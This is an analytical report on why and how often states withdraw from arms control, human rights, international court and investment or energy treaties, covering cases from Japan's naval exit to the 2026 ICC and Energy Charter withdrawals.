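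Other governments can dispute a state's reasons for withdrawing but have not been able to block an exit by doing so. In April 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia, the three governments that keep the Non-Proliferation Treaty's records, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons qualified as grounds for withdrawal. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider in May. North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal only in June, after talks with the United States.

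Governments tend to publicly explain their withdrawals even when a treaty does not require them to cite extraordinary events. The Open Skies Treaty required only six months' notice, but the United States explained its withdrawal with a detailed account of Russia's restrictions on flights.

The withdrawal clauses of the two humanitarian conventions require a departing state to explain its reasons and give six months' notice, but not to claim that its supreme interests are in danger. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) quotes this restriction in full.

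That rule prevented Ukraine from leaving lawfully during the war. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the Ottawa convention from 17 July 2025. The other members rejected this in December and affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension.

The rule may unintentionally encourage states at peace to withdraw while the threat of war is still uncertain. A government that expects to be attacked has to give notice at least six months before the war starts, or it will be bound by the treaty until the war ends. None of the five governments gave this reason in its notice, so it is only a plausible contributing factor.

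### What notice periods allowed

Notice periods are supposed to give the other members time to change the departing state's mind. The only clear success among these cases came in 1993, when North Korea suspended its first notice. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, and the agreement lasted until 2002.

The two years' notice required by the Washington naval treaty did not keep Japan from leaving. After Japan gave notice in 1934, the naval powers held a conference, but Japan walked out in January 1936 when the others refused to accept equal limits. The six months' notice required by the INF Treaty did not prevent the US withdrawal either, even though the United States had first given Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The length of the notice seems to matter less than whether the other side can offer something the departing state will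 accept.

Departing states also used the notice period to prepare. Japan designed its *Yamato* battleships, which were far larger than the Washington Naval Treaty allowed, and laid down the first in November 1937, ten months after the limits ended. The United States broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska two days after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the end of the INF Treaty, which would have banned the missile.

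By contrast, some states that left the Ottawa convention had no mines left to use. Latvia had destroyed its stockpile by 2010, according to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025). Finland could only start planning to reintroduce mines, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to begin new mine production after leaving. Lithuania had never possessed cluster munitions, according to the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* (2024).

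How quickly a withdrawal becomes dangerous depends on both the notice period and the time the state needs to rebuild the capability it gave up. Destroying stockpiles gives other members more warning, while allowing research and design to continue gives them less.

Political announcements can provide further warning. President Donald Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, more than nine months before the treaty ended. The four defence ministers also announced their intention to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention about nine months before the first exits took effect.

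### Which conditions came before exit

Fourteen cases, several of them linked, are too few to estimate the separate effect of each condition. Researchers can still compare a state that withdrew with similar states that stayed, or with itself at an earlier date.

The six exits from humanitarian treaties best fit the explanation that states withdraw when they face new threats. Russia's neighbours had joined these treaties while relations were calmer. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) says that these states began to reconsider after the 2022 invasion. Their withdrawal notices are consistent with this. Latvia's cites the date of the invasion, and Estonia's describes leaving as a limited response to an acute threat.

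Threat is a weaker explanation for the withdrawals of Germany, North Korea and Russia. They also claimed to be under threat, but each had done much to create the confrontation it was in. Japan wanted a larger navy than the treaty allowed, partly to support its expansion in Asia, and faced no sudden new danger in 1934.

Threats don't usually lead to exit either. Many members of the Ottawa convention have fought wars since joining, including Ethiopia, Iraq and Mali, and none has left. The armed-conflict rule may have discouraged some of them from leaving, but it cannot explain why Russia's neighbours stayed after 2014, when they were at peace and the danger had visibly increased.

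States were slow to respond even to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania gave its first notice of withdrawal thirty months later, and the notices of withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention came after forty months. Such a shock would be a useful early warning of withdrawal, although most of the members that experienced a smaller shock in 2014 gave no sign of leaving.

**A rival's non-compliance.** A rival's breach was the main stated reason for only two of the fourteen exits, the American departures from the INF and Open Skies treaties. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but stayed in it for another five years, so the breach alone did not cause the withdrawal.

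An earlier breach did not cause a withdrawal. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States left the treaty twelve years later, for an unrelated reason. States appear to withdraw over a violation mainly when the violator refuses to correct it and they no longer gain much from staying.

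Withdrawals more often involve concerns about states outside the treaty. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, it cited the missile programmes of states that were not parties. China, which the INF Treaty did not bind, was a secondary reason for the US withdrawal from that treaty in 2019. All six withdrawals from humanitarian disarmament treaties were responses to Russia, which had never joined them.

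In its cluster munitions notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), Lithuania explained that it had hoped all the other states in its region would join, but not all of them had. In its Ottawa notice, it added that Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, a member, so membership did not protect a country from the weapon. According to the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland feared that hostile states would exploit the military advantage its restraint gave them.

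The absence of major powers did not cause the withdrawals by itself. Russia, China and the United States were already outside the Ottawa convention when the five governments joined it. The five left when they came to think Russia was more likely to attack them. An important state's absence can weaken a treaty for decades without doing visible harm.

The American cases give some support to change of government as a predictor of withdrawal. Republican presidents made all three withdrawals, and Trump made two of them. Barack Obama and Trump faced the same alleged breach of the INF Treaty, but only Trump withdrew. However, when Joe Biden replaced Trump in 2021, he decided against rejoining Open Skies, which Trump had left.

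Elsewhere, there is little evidence that a change of leader or governing party predicts withdrawal. Germany, North Korea and Russia left treaties under leaders who had been in power for years. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention under a conservative-led government and the Ottawa convention under a Social Democratic one, after an election that changed the governing coalition. Parliaments in all five countries that left the Ottawa convention approved the exits by large majorities. Party politics seems to have mattered little in those countries because they faced a serious shared threat.

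Relative power doesn't explain the cases well either, although Leeds and Savun found that a change in it made alliance violations about two and a half times as likely. Japan was a rising naval power when it left, and the United States had no equal in 2001. These exits are consistent with the explanation that strong states leave when a limit prevents them from using an advantage, and they are evidence against the idea that it is usually declining states that leave.

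The best predictor of withdrawal so far is a combination of three conditions. The state thinks it needs the weapon, a state outside the treaty has it, and there is recent evidence that the outside state will attack. All six withdrawals from humanitarian arms control treaties meet these conditions, but they all stem from one war, so the combination may predict poorly elsewhere.

### The treaties that states never signed

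States can withdraw only from treaties they were willing to make. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that these treaties are exceptions. Rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so should often leave them better off, since they would spend less and keep the same balance between them.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is a trade-off in monitoring. If two rivals agree to limit their missiles, each needs enough access to the other's bases and factories to be confident that it would notice cheating. But the same access reveals where the missiles are, how well they work and where the defences are weak, which would help the inspecting side in an attack. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, no version of the agreement works for both.

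Even a state that intends to comply fully may refuse inspections because it has other secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman found evidence for the trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

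The theory also fits some of the exits. North Korea gave its first withdrawal notice after inspectors demanded access to sites that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over and photograph each other's territory, broke down over how much Russia would let others see and who would receive images of Russian territory. Both disputes were about monitoring, which hardly mattered in the Ottawa exits.

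States could accept the surviving treaties partly because they found ways to avoid the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side checked the other mainly by satellite, without entering its bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, but the inspected state can cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. The Ottawa convention has no routine inspections, and members report on their own compliance. States can probably tolerate this because a secret stock of landmines would rarely decide a war.

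The exit rates above therefore describe agreements for which monitoring was relatively easy or cheating mattered relatively little. An agreement that required more intrusive monitoring of something more valuable could well lose members faster, if governments concluded it at all. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody can observe exits from treaties that states refused to sign.

The INF Treaty is some evidence that an agreement with intrusive monitoring can last. Inspectors from each side visited the other's missile sites for thirteen years, during which the two countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles and neither gave notice of withdrawal. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty scheduled, and the missile that later led the United States to withdraw appeared only after that.

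## Studies of exit from human rights treaties and international courts

Governments left arms control treaties mainly because of what other states had done or might do. Human rights treaties govern how a state treats people under its own control, so a government gains nothing by leaving the Convention against Torture if a neighbour starts torturing prisoners. A government is more likely to leave because of domestic politics or a ruling against it by an international body.

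### The core treaties and their complaints procedures

Five of the UN's nine core human rights treaties have an exit clause: the conventions on racial discrimination, torture, children, migrant workers and disability. The ICCPR and the treaties on economic and social rights, discrimination against women and enforced disappearance have none. According to Helfer, most commentators think that states cannot lawfully leave those four. They rely partly on the Human Rights Committee, the UN body of experts that monitors the ICCPR. When North Korea tried to leave the ICCPR in 1997, the committee reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a country, so a change of government cannot take them away.

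By the end of 2025, no state had successfully withdrawn from any of the nine treaties. Judging by when states joined, the five with exit clauses had accumulated more than 20,000 membership-years by then. With no exits in 20,000 membership-years, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the exit rate is about 0.015 per cent a year, or one exit in 6,700 membership-years. Even that upper limit is below the range for unilateral exits from treaties in general, which supports the view that labour conventions account for much of the high human rights share in Schmidt's data.

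States have been more willing to leave the ICCPR's First Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, than the ICCPR itself. The protocol's parties have given five notices of withdrawal in roughly 4,000 membership-years, or one per 800. The notices came from Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Guyana and Belarus. This suggests that governments object more to outside scrutiny than to the obligations themselves, but the comparison is imperfect because a government that disliked the whole ICCPR could lawfully leave the protocol but not the ICCPR.

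The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights shows the same pattern more strongly. Individuals can sue a state there directly only if that state has made a declaration allowing it. Twelve states had done so by March 2025, and five of them (Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia) had withdrawn the declaration. All five remained parties to the treaty that created the court, so a count of treaty exits would not include these withdrawals.

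### Principled and pragmatic exit

Bang-Jensen divides exits into two types. In a principled exit, the state leaves because it rejects the norm in the treaty, regardless of how likely enforcement is. In a pragmatic exit, it leaves to avoid a consequence under the treaty for something it has done or expects to do. In this theory, an exit requires some change related to the treaty. Whether the state then leaves depends on how precise and enforceable the treaty is, and on what the state's leaders think makes international law legitimate.

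The main test of principled exit concerns old ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protection, such as bans on night work in factories. Using survival models, Bang-Jensen found that states with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave these conventions. If exit showed hostility to rights, one would expect the reverse. Bang-Jensen also interviewed 42 ILO staff and delegates to learn why governments had left.

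European law may also explain some of these exits. In 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that France's ban on night work by women conflicted with European Community rules on equal treatment. France, Italy and several other members then left the ILO's 1948 night work convention in early 1992, just before the window for leaving, which opens every ten years, closed. These countries had comparatively strong women's rights, but they also had to resolve a conflict between the convention and Community law. A model would have to separate the effects of Community membership and women's rights.

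Bang-Jensen also tested whether political trust predicts exit, using data from 1999 to 2019 from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. High trust in political institutions was associated with more principled exits and fewer pragmatic ones. This may help explain why Sweden and the Netherlands leave so many treaties. The result is less useful for forecasting exits from human rights courts, because most governments that have left them are outside Europe and the survey doesn't cover them. Trust also tends to be higher in rich countries with capable ministries, which could produce the same association.

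Two recent cases involving the Istanbul Convention, a 2011 Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, look principled. The convention has an expert group that monitors its members, but no court. Turkey, the first state to ratify it, gave notice in March 2021 and left on 1 July. The government complained that campaigners were using the convention to promote the acceptance of homosexuality. The withdrawal did not follow an adverse ruling or a change of government; Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led the country since 2003.

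Latvia's parliament voted to leave on 30 October 2025, less than two years after ratifying the convention, with one of the governing parties siding with the opposition. President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent the law back, and in November parliament postponed its decision until after the October 2026 election. Withdrawal requires a notice to the Council of Europe, so the vote alone did not start it. Latvia fits the theory poorly in one respect. Bang-Jensen associates principled exit with high trust, but Latvians have long reported low trust in their parliament and parties.

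Exits meant to avoid prosecution are often hard to distinguish from exits made on principle, because a government avoiding prosecution has good reason to claim it is acting on principle. The timing of an exit can be better evidence of the motive than the stated reason.

### Death sentences and the Caribbean exits

The clearest pragmatic exits came from the Caribbean in the late 1990s. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for several former British colonies, ruled in a Jamaican case that holding a prisoner on death row for more than about five years before execution was inhuman. Condemned prisoners could also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee and, in some countries, to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Those bodies often took years to decide, so a government that waited for them risked passing the five-year limit and losing the power to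 carry out the sentence.

Jamaica gave notice in October 1997 that it was leaving the First Optional Protocol. Trinidad and Tobago gave notice in May 1998 that it was leaving both the protocol and the American Convention on Human Rights. It hanged nine men in June 1999, within two weeks after its exit from the American Convention took effect.

Trinidad and Tobago first tried to remove one obligation under the protocol and keep the rest. After withdrawing, it rejoined at once with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners under sentence of death, and Guyana did the same in 1999. Later that year the Human Rights Committee ruled Trinidad and Tobago's reservation invalid. The government left entirely only after that ruling, giving notice again in March 2000 without rejoining.

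A new government does not explain these exits well, because Jamaica's governing party had been in office since 1989 and Trinidad and Tobago's government was two and a half years old. The Privy Council's ruling explains the timing much better, but it was not enough by itself to cause an exit. Barbados and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines also had the death penalty and were subject to the same ruling, yet stayed in the protocol.

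### Venezuela, Peru and the Inter-American Court

Venezuela gave notice of withdrawal from the American Convention in September 2012, less than three months after the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against it over the treatment of a prisoner. The court had already decided more than a dozen cases against the country. President Hugo Chávez had been in power since 1999, so the withdrawal did not follow a change of government.

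Chávez had accepted several years of unfavourable rulings before withdrawing, so it is difficult to attribute the exit to any one of them. The accumulated rulings, the government's growing hostility to the court and the approaching presidential election may all have contributed. Comparing Venezuela with itself in earlier years can show that losing a case was not enough to cause withdrawal, but it cannot separate the effects of these three factors.

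In 1999, President Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru attempted a narrower exit, announcing that it was leaving the court's jurisdiction immediately while remaining in the American Convention. The court held that the convention did not permit this. After Fujimori fell from power, a new government cancelled the attempt in 2001.

### Twelve notices at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. A member can leave the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on one year's notice. Twelve states have given notice since the court opened in 2002.

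| State | Notice | Last change of ruler | ICC proceedings beforehand | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2016 | 2009 | Over its failure to arrest Sudan's president | Cancelled 2017 |
| Burundi | 2016 | 2005 | Preliminary examination | Left 2017 |
| The Gambia | 2016 | 1994, coup | None | Cancelled 2017 |
| Philippines | 2018 | 2016, election | Preliminary examination | Left 2019 |
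| Hungary | 2025 | 2010, election | Over its failure to arrest Israel's prime minister | Cancelled 2026 |
| Niger | 2026 | 2023, coup | None | Leaves June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso | 2026 | 2022, coup | None | Leaves June 2027 |
| Mali | 2026 | 2021, coup | Investigation since 2013, at Mali's request | Leaves June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 2026 | 2026, US forces captured the president | Investigation since 2021 | Leaves 2027 |
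| Chad | 2026 | 2021, military takeover | Criticised for not arresting Sudan's president | Leaves 2027 |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | 2026 | 2023 | None | Leaves 2027 |
| Tajikistan | 2026 | 1992 | Criticised for not arresting Russia's president | Leaves November 2027 |

Eight of the twelve withdrawal notices followed proceedings or formal criticism. Prosecutors had opened preliminary examinations, the stage before a full investigation, into killings linked to the governments of Burundi and the Philippines. Burundi gave notice six months after its examination opened, and the Philippines did so after five weeks. A regression on yearly data could not show which came first in the Philippines, because the examination and the notice both fell in 2018.

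Leaving the International Criminal Court did not protect people from cases about crimes committed before the exit. Judges authorised a full investigation in Burundi two days before its exit took effect, and one in the Philippines more than two years after its exit. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reported that Rodrigo Duterte, the president who took the Philippines out, was in the court's custody awaiting trial. A government that understands this has less to gain from leaving after crimes have been committed, although leaving can still limit the court's power over future crimes.

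South Africa's dispute with the ICC began in 2015, when the government let Sudan's visiting president, Omar al-Bashir, leave the country even though the court wanted him for genocide. Bang-Jensen compares South Africa with Burundi, which also had a specific clash with the court but left because it saw no way to reconcile its position with the treaty. South Africa later planned to use the treaty's dispute provisions to ask the International Court of Justice whether it had to arrest a serving head of state.

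The strength of domestic courts is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. In February 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not withdraw without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice the next month. Burundi's government faced no comparable check. The two countries also differed in the nature of the dispute, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered more.

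The Gambia gave notice that it would leave the ICC, although the court had brought no case against it. President Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in a coup 22 years earlier, lost an election three weeks after giving notice, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal.

### The exits announced since 2025

Hungary's attempted exit ended in much the same way. Viktor Orbán's government announced the withdrawal around the time of a visit by Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the ICC wanted for alleged war crimes in Gaza. Hungary did not arrest him, and the court opened a non-compliance procedure, according to Central European Times. Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025).

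After Orbán lost power, the new parliament voted to stay, as DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court* reported. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) dates the cancellation to 29 May 2026, four days before the exit would have taken effect.

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC). All three have military governments that took power in coups between 2020 and 2023, according to allAfrica's *As Sahel States Withdraw From ICC, NGOs Warn of 'Impunity'* (2026). But they didn't notify the UN until June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026), so the one-year notice period began nine months after the announcement. A researcher who dated these exits from news reports of the announcement would put them in the wrong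 year.

The coups are a more likely cause of the exits than ICC proceedings. Only Mali was under investigation, and the resulting trials were of jihadists, not soldiers. Human Rights Watch points out that all three governments face growing condemnation for atrocities by their own forces, so they may have been trying to avoid future cases. They had also left the West African regional bloc together and built closer ties with Russia, whose president faces an ICC arrest warrant. The coups could have led to the exits in any of these ways.

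In July 2026 the United States began a campaign to persuade members to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC). Quell reports that an American official phoned Chad on 23 July to ask it to reconsider its membership, and that Chad announced its exit four days later, citing the call. Venezuela had announced its withdrawal on 25 July, according to AFP's *ICC calls on Chad, Venezuela to reconsider withdrawals* (2026). Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026) suggests that Naoero followed in September, when most leaders who spoke about the court defended it.

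Chad is the best evidence that the campaign caused an exit, because of the timing and because its government said so. Venezuela is much harder to interpret because foreign pressure, a new leader and an adverse proceeding all preceded its exit. American forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, the ruling party was in talks with the opposition that Washington backed, and the ICC was investigating the security forces.

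Tajikistan became the fourth state to give notice of withdrawal since the campaign began, but Russia may have influenced its decision more than the United States did. In March, the ICC had criticised Tajikistan for failing to arrest President Vladimir Putin during a 2025 visit. Tajikistan sent its notice on 20 November 2026, the day Putin visited again, according to Meduza's *On day of Putin’s visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026). The United Nations' *Tajikistan* (2026) gives 20 November 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect.

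Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reported that seven of the International Criminal Court's 125 members had given notice and were in the year before withdrawal takes effect. The court had accumulated about 2,800 membership-years by early December 2026. States gave five notices in the first 2,700 of these, a rate of 0.19 per cent a year, and seven in 2026, about 6 per cent of the membership. The seven decisions were not independent, because three came from allied military governments and at least some of the others resulted from a campaign by one powerful non-member.

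The rate of completed exits is much lower so far, at two in 2,800 membership-years, or 0.07 per cent a year. Governments cancelled three of the five notices whose one-year period has ended. Two of the cancellations followed a change of government and the other followed a court ruling. In each state that left, the same president was in office when the government gave notice and when the exit took effect. Five cases are too few for a reliable forecast, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of notices that end in departure runs from about 5 to 85 per cent.

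At the ICC, new governments have so far been more important in stopping withdrawals already under way than in causing them. Statistical studies mostly miss this because regressions usually treat a change of government as a possible cause of exit, and counts such as Helfer's drop cancelled notices. A one-year notice period leaves time for an election or a court ruling to stop a withdrawal, although a military government that holds no elections is unlikely to be replaced in this way.

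### The states that stayed

Forecasting exit from adverse proceedings requires counting all the states that faced them and finding how many left. A list of exits, which omits the states that stayed, makes proceedings look like a strong predictor because they came before eight of the twelve ICC withdrawal notices.

Failures to arrest visiting leaders give a rough idea of how often members give notice of withdrawal after a dispute with the ICC. The court has criticised or opened proceedings against at least ten members for letting a wanted leader visit freely. South Africa, Hungary and Tajikistan gave notice within about sixteen months of the visit or the court's criticism. Malawi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Djibouti, Uganda, Jordan and Mongolia have not given notice. Chad did so only in 2026, more than a decade after judges criticised it for hosting al-Bashir. So about three in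 ten gave notice soon after such a dispute, and two of those three later reversed the decision.

Kenya had a stronger motive than any of these states. In 2013 its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and deputy president, William Ruto, were facing trial at the ICC, and its parliament voted to leave the court. The government never gave notice of withdrawal. Instead, it lobbied other African states and the UN Security Council, and both cases had collapsed by 2016. A study of exits alone would omit Kenya, even though its experience shows that a government can fight a prosecution while remaining in the treaty.

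The largest comparison comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which has found violations in more than 20,000 judgments. Greece is the only state to have completed a voluntary withdrawal. Russia announced its departure in March 2022, a day before the other members expelled it. Greece left in 1969, two years after a coup and following an official finding that its military government had tortured prisoners. It returned in 1974, when that government fell. A coup and an adverse finding can precede an exit together, but adverse findings are so common in Europe that they predict almost nothing by themselves.

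Whether a state withdraws probably depends more on what a ruling requires than on whether the state lost. Most European judgments require compensation or a change in the law that a government can accept. The Caribbean governments stood to lose the power to carry out executions, and Duterte faced possible imprisonment. Large financial awards may also be hard to accept, and some governments have left investment treaties after losing expensive arbitration cases.

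## Trade, investment and environmental agreements when compliance becomes costly

Under economic and environmental agreements, the burden of compliance often takes the form of an arbitration award, a tariff or an emission limit, with a known date and sometimes a monetary value. Researchers can therefore check whether the burden increased before a state withdrew, and whether other states with similar burdens stayed. This is harder to do for human rights treaties, because the burden of complying with them is hard to measure or date.

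### How often investment treaties end

A bilateral investment treaty is an agreement between two states to protect each other's investors. Most of these treaties let a foreign company take the host government to an international tribunal, a procedure called investor–state arbitration. A government that bans a mine or cuts an energy subsidy may then owe the company compensation, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars.

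States had signed 3,369 investment agreements by the end of 2025 and had ended at least 600 of them, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The total includes broader economic agreements with investment rules, but 2,865 are bilateral investment treaties.

The way these agreements end has changed, as figures in UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) show.

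| Period | Ended without replacement | Replaced by a new agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 6 | 57 |
| 2005–2014 | 68 | 78 |
| 2015–2024 | 338 | 41 |

Much of the jump in the last decade came from coordinated departures. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two EU members conflicted with EU law, and more than twenty members later agreed to end such treaties among themselves. Of the agreements that ended without replacement, 52 per cent ended by consent, 43 per cent (about 177) were denounced by one side, and 4 per cent expired.

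In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) count nearly the same number, 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021. India made 75 of them, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21, together more than two-thirds of the total.

If about 1,800 bilateral treaties were in force in an average year of that period, states ended 0.36 per cent of them unilaterally each year. Either of a treaty's two members can end it, so the annual rate per member is half that, about 0.18 per cent, or one exit in 550 membership-years. This is above the range for unilateral exits from multilateral treaties, which ran from one in 1,000 to one in 4,300. Without the three governments that ended the most treaties, the rate falls to about one in 1,800, within that range. The average mostly reflects a few governments that reviewed all their investment treaties at once.

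That wave has passed. UNCTAD recorded one unilateral termination in 2024 and three in 2025, a year in which states signed 44 new agreements.

### Whether arbitration claims lead to exit

*When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) provides the best test of compliance costs. The study followed 2,043 bilateral treaties until 2010 and recorded 177 renegotiations, counting both amendments and replacement treaties. It used a survival model to examine whether a treaty was more likely to be renegotiated after investors brought new claims against either of its members.

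Haftel and Thompson's model predicts that about 15 per cent of investment treaties will be renegotiated within thirty years if neither member faces investor claims, and about 25 per cent if the two together face at least three claims in every three-year period. Those shares correspond to yearly rates of roughly 0.5 and 1 per cent, so frequent claims nearly double the yearly rate of renegotiation. The result became stronger when they added the 31 treaties that states had terminated by 2010.

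Governments seem to learn mainly from claims brought against them. South Africa, for example, reconsidered its investment treaties after European mining investors challenged its rules on black ownership, although the case did not end in an award against it. A rise in claims worldwide did not make renegotiation more likely, and neither did renegotiation by neighbouring countries.

These results show that costs lead governments to change their treaties, but renegotiation is a much milder step than exit, and terminations were too rare before 2010 to test separately. The estimate also probably overstates the effect of the claims themselves, because a government that nationalises oil fields, for example, will attract claims and may want to leave its treaties anyway. Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019) report in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* that states had renegotiated or terminated about 300 agreements.

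*Strategized Exit* (Wu 2024) covers the later wave, using a sample of 473 treaties and 112 countries over 50 years. States had unilaterally ended 160 of these treaties, or 34 per cent. This is not a base rate, because the sample apparently includes most of the world's unilateral terminations but only a small part of the treaties still in force.

Wu's main regressions have at most 138 observations and compare unilateral termination with other ways of changing a treaty, such as replacing it. They therefore test how a dissatisfied government acts more than whether it acts. A government was more likely to end a treaty alone if its country had risen in the World Bank's ranking of business conditions. The odds rose by about 7 per cent for each place gained, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to 15 per cent. Wu's explanation is that a country popular with investors can threaten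 to leave to get better terms.

Past arbitration claims had no statistically significant effect in this test. The estimate is positive but very imprecise, so it doesn't contradict Haftel and Thompson. The estimate for democratisation is even less informative, since its standard error is about a hundred times as large as the estimate itself.

Indonesia fits Wu's theory well. It unilaterally ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, although Singapore was its largest foreign investor. The two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. India sent termination notices to 57 countries in July 2016 and asked them to renegotiate.

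Wu points out that most states that have faced investors' arbitration claims have never terminated an investment treaty, and that some states with few or no claims have. Argentina has faced over 60 known claims, more than any other country, and still belongs to the main convention on investment arbitration.

The ICSID Convention created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a part of the World Bank Group that administers many of the cases foreign investors bring against states. Four states have left the convention: Bolivia in 2007, Ecuador in 2010, Venezuela in 2012 and Honduras in 2024. Based on when states joined, that is about one exit for every 1,600 years of membership, added up across all members. All four were facing claims or had taken measures likely to provoke them. Honduras gave notice fourteen months after the developers of a special economic zone had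 claimed about $10.8 billion.

A state that leaves ICSID can still face arbitration because its investment treaties remain in force, and many of them offer investors another set of arbitration rules. To stop all claims, a government has to end the treaties too, and even then claims may remain possible for some time.

### Obligations that outlast the exit

Most investment treaties contain a sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investments for a set period after the treaty ends. According to UNCTAD, the protection can last up to 25 years. It does not cover investments made after the exit.

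Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments in about fifty countries, on 1 January 2016, but then spent years defending a claim under it. The British oil company Rockhopper brought the claim in 2017 over Italy's ban on drilling near its coast. In 2022 a tribunal awarded Rockhopper €190 million plus interest, according to CAN Europe's *Fresh wave of countries abandons Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). A review committee annulled the award in 2025.

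The EU may now face the same problem. It left the Energy Charter Treaty in June 2025, but ExxonMobil began arbitration against it under that treaty in November 2026 (George, *ExxonMobil Challenges EU Carbon Capture Mandates Under ECT*, 2026). ExxonMobil is disputing rules that force oil companies to invest in carbon storage (Euronews, *ExxonMobil sues Brussels over carbon storage rules*, 2026). Since the EU had already left, the claim presumably relies on the sunset clause.

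A sunset clause keeps protecting existing investments for a period after a state withdraws from an investment treaty, which makes costly claims less likely to lead to withdrawal. A government that leaves because of expensive claims gets little relief at first, since the investors most likely to sue are already in the country and still covered. Leaving is almost useless as a way to escape one particular claim.

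Two states that end a treaty together can also cancel its sunset clause, and they did so in 94 per cent of the terminations by consent for which UNCTAD had information. This gives a dissatisfied state a good reason to negotiate, and it may explain why termination by consent is more common than denunciation.

Wu suggests that the sunset clause can also help the state that leaves. Existing investors stay protected, so the government doesn't drive them away. But the partner's future investors have no protection until the two states agree on a new treaty, which gives the partner a reason to negotiate quickly. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and the paper is inconsistent about whether long or short sunset periods make the tactic more attractive.

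### The rush out of the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty took effect in 1998, and by November 2022 Italy was the only full member that had left, a rate of one exit in about 1,140 membership-years. At least sixteen more states have since given notice of withdrawal. The table combines dates from the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty* with later notifications.

| Year of notice | Members giving notice |
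|---|---|
| 2014 | Italy |
| 2022 | France, Germany, Poland |
| 2023 | Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| 2024 | Portugal, Spain, United Kingdom, Netherlands, Denmark, the EU and Euratom |
| 2025 | Lithuania |
| 2026 | Iceland, Ireland, Romania, Moldova, Sweden |

Twelve of the 51 states that had joined the Energy Charter Treaty have now left. Lithuania left most recently, on 8 August 2026, the date given in the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2025). The five states that gave notice in 2026, including Moldova on 29 September and Sweden on 6 October, will leave during 2027 (Energy Charter Secretariat, 2026). Sixteen notices in about 180 membership-years is a rate of 9 per cent a year, roughly a hundred times the earlier rate.

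Compliance costs partly explain withdrawals from the Energy Charter Treaty. Governments planning to close coal plants or stop drilling could expect claims from energy companies, and several had already received them. Iceland justified its exit by citing its climate goals, according to IISD's *Climate Commitments Drive Iceland’s Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). Moldova's energy ministry considered the treaty incompatible with the move to renewable energy, according to Interfax's *Moldova withdraws from Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

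The number of claims a state had faced under the Energy Charter Treaty didn't predict when it left. Spain had faced about fifty, far more than any other member, mostly over cuts to renewable energy subsidies. But it gave notice after France, Poland, Luxembourg and Slovenia, which had all faced many fewer.

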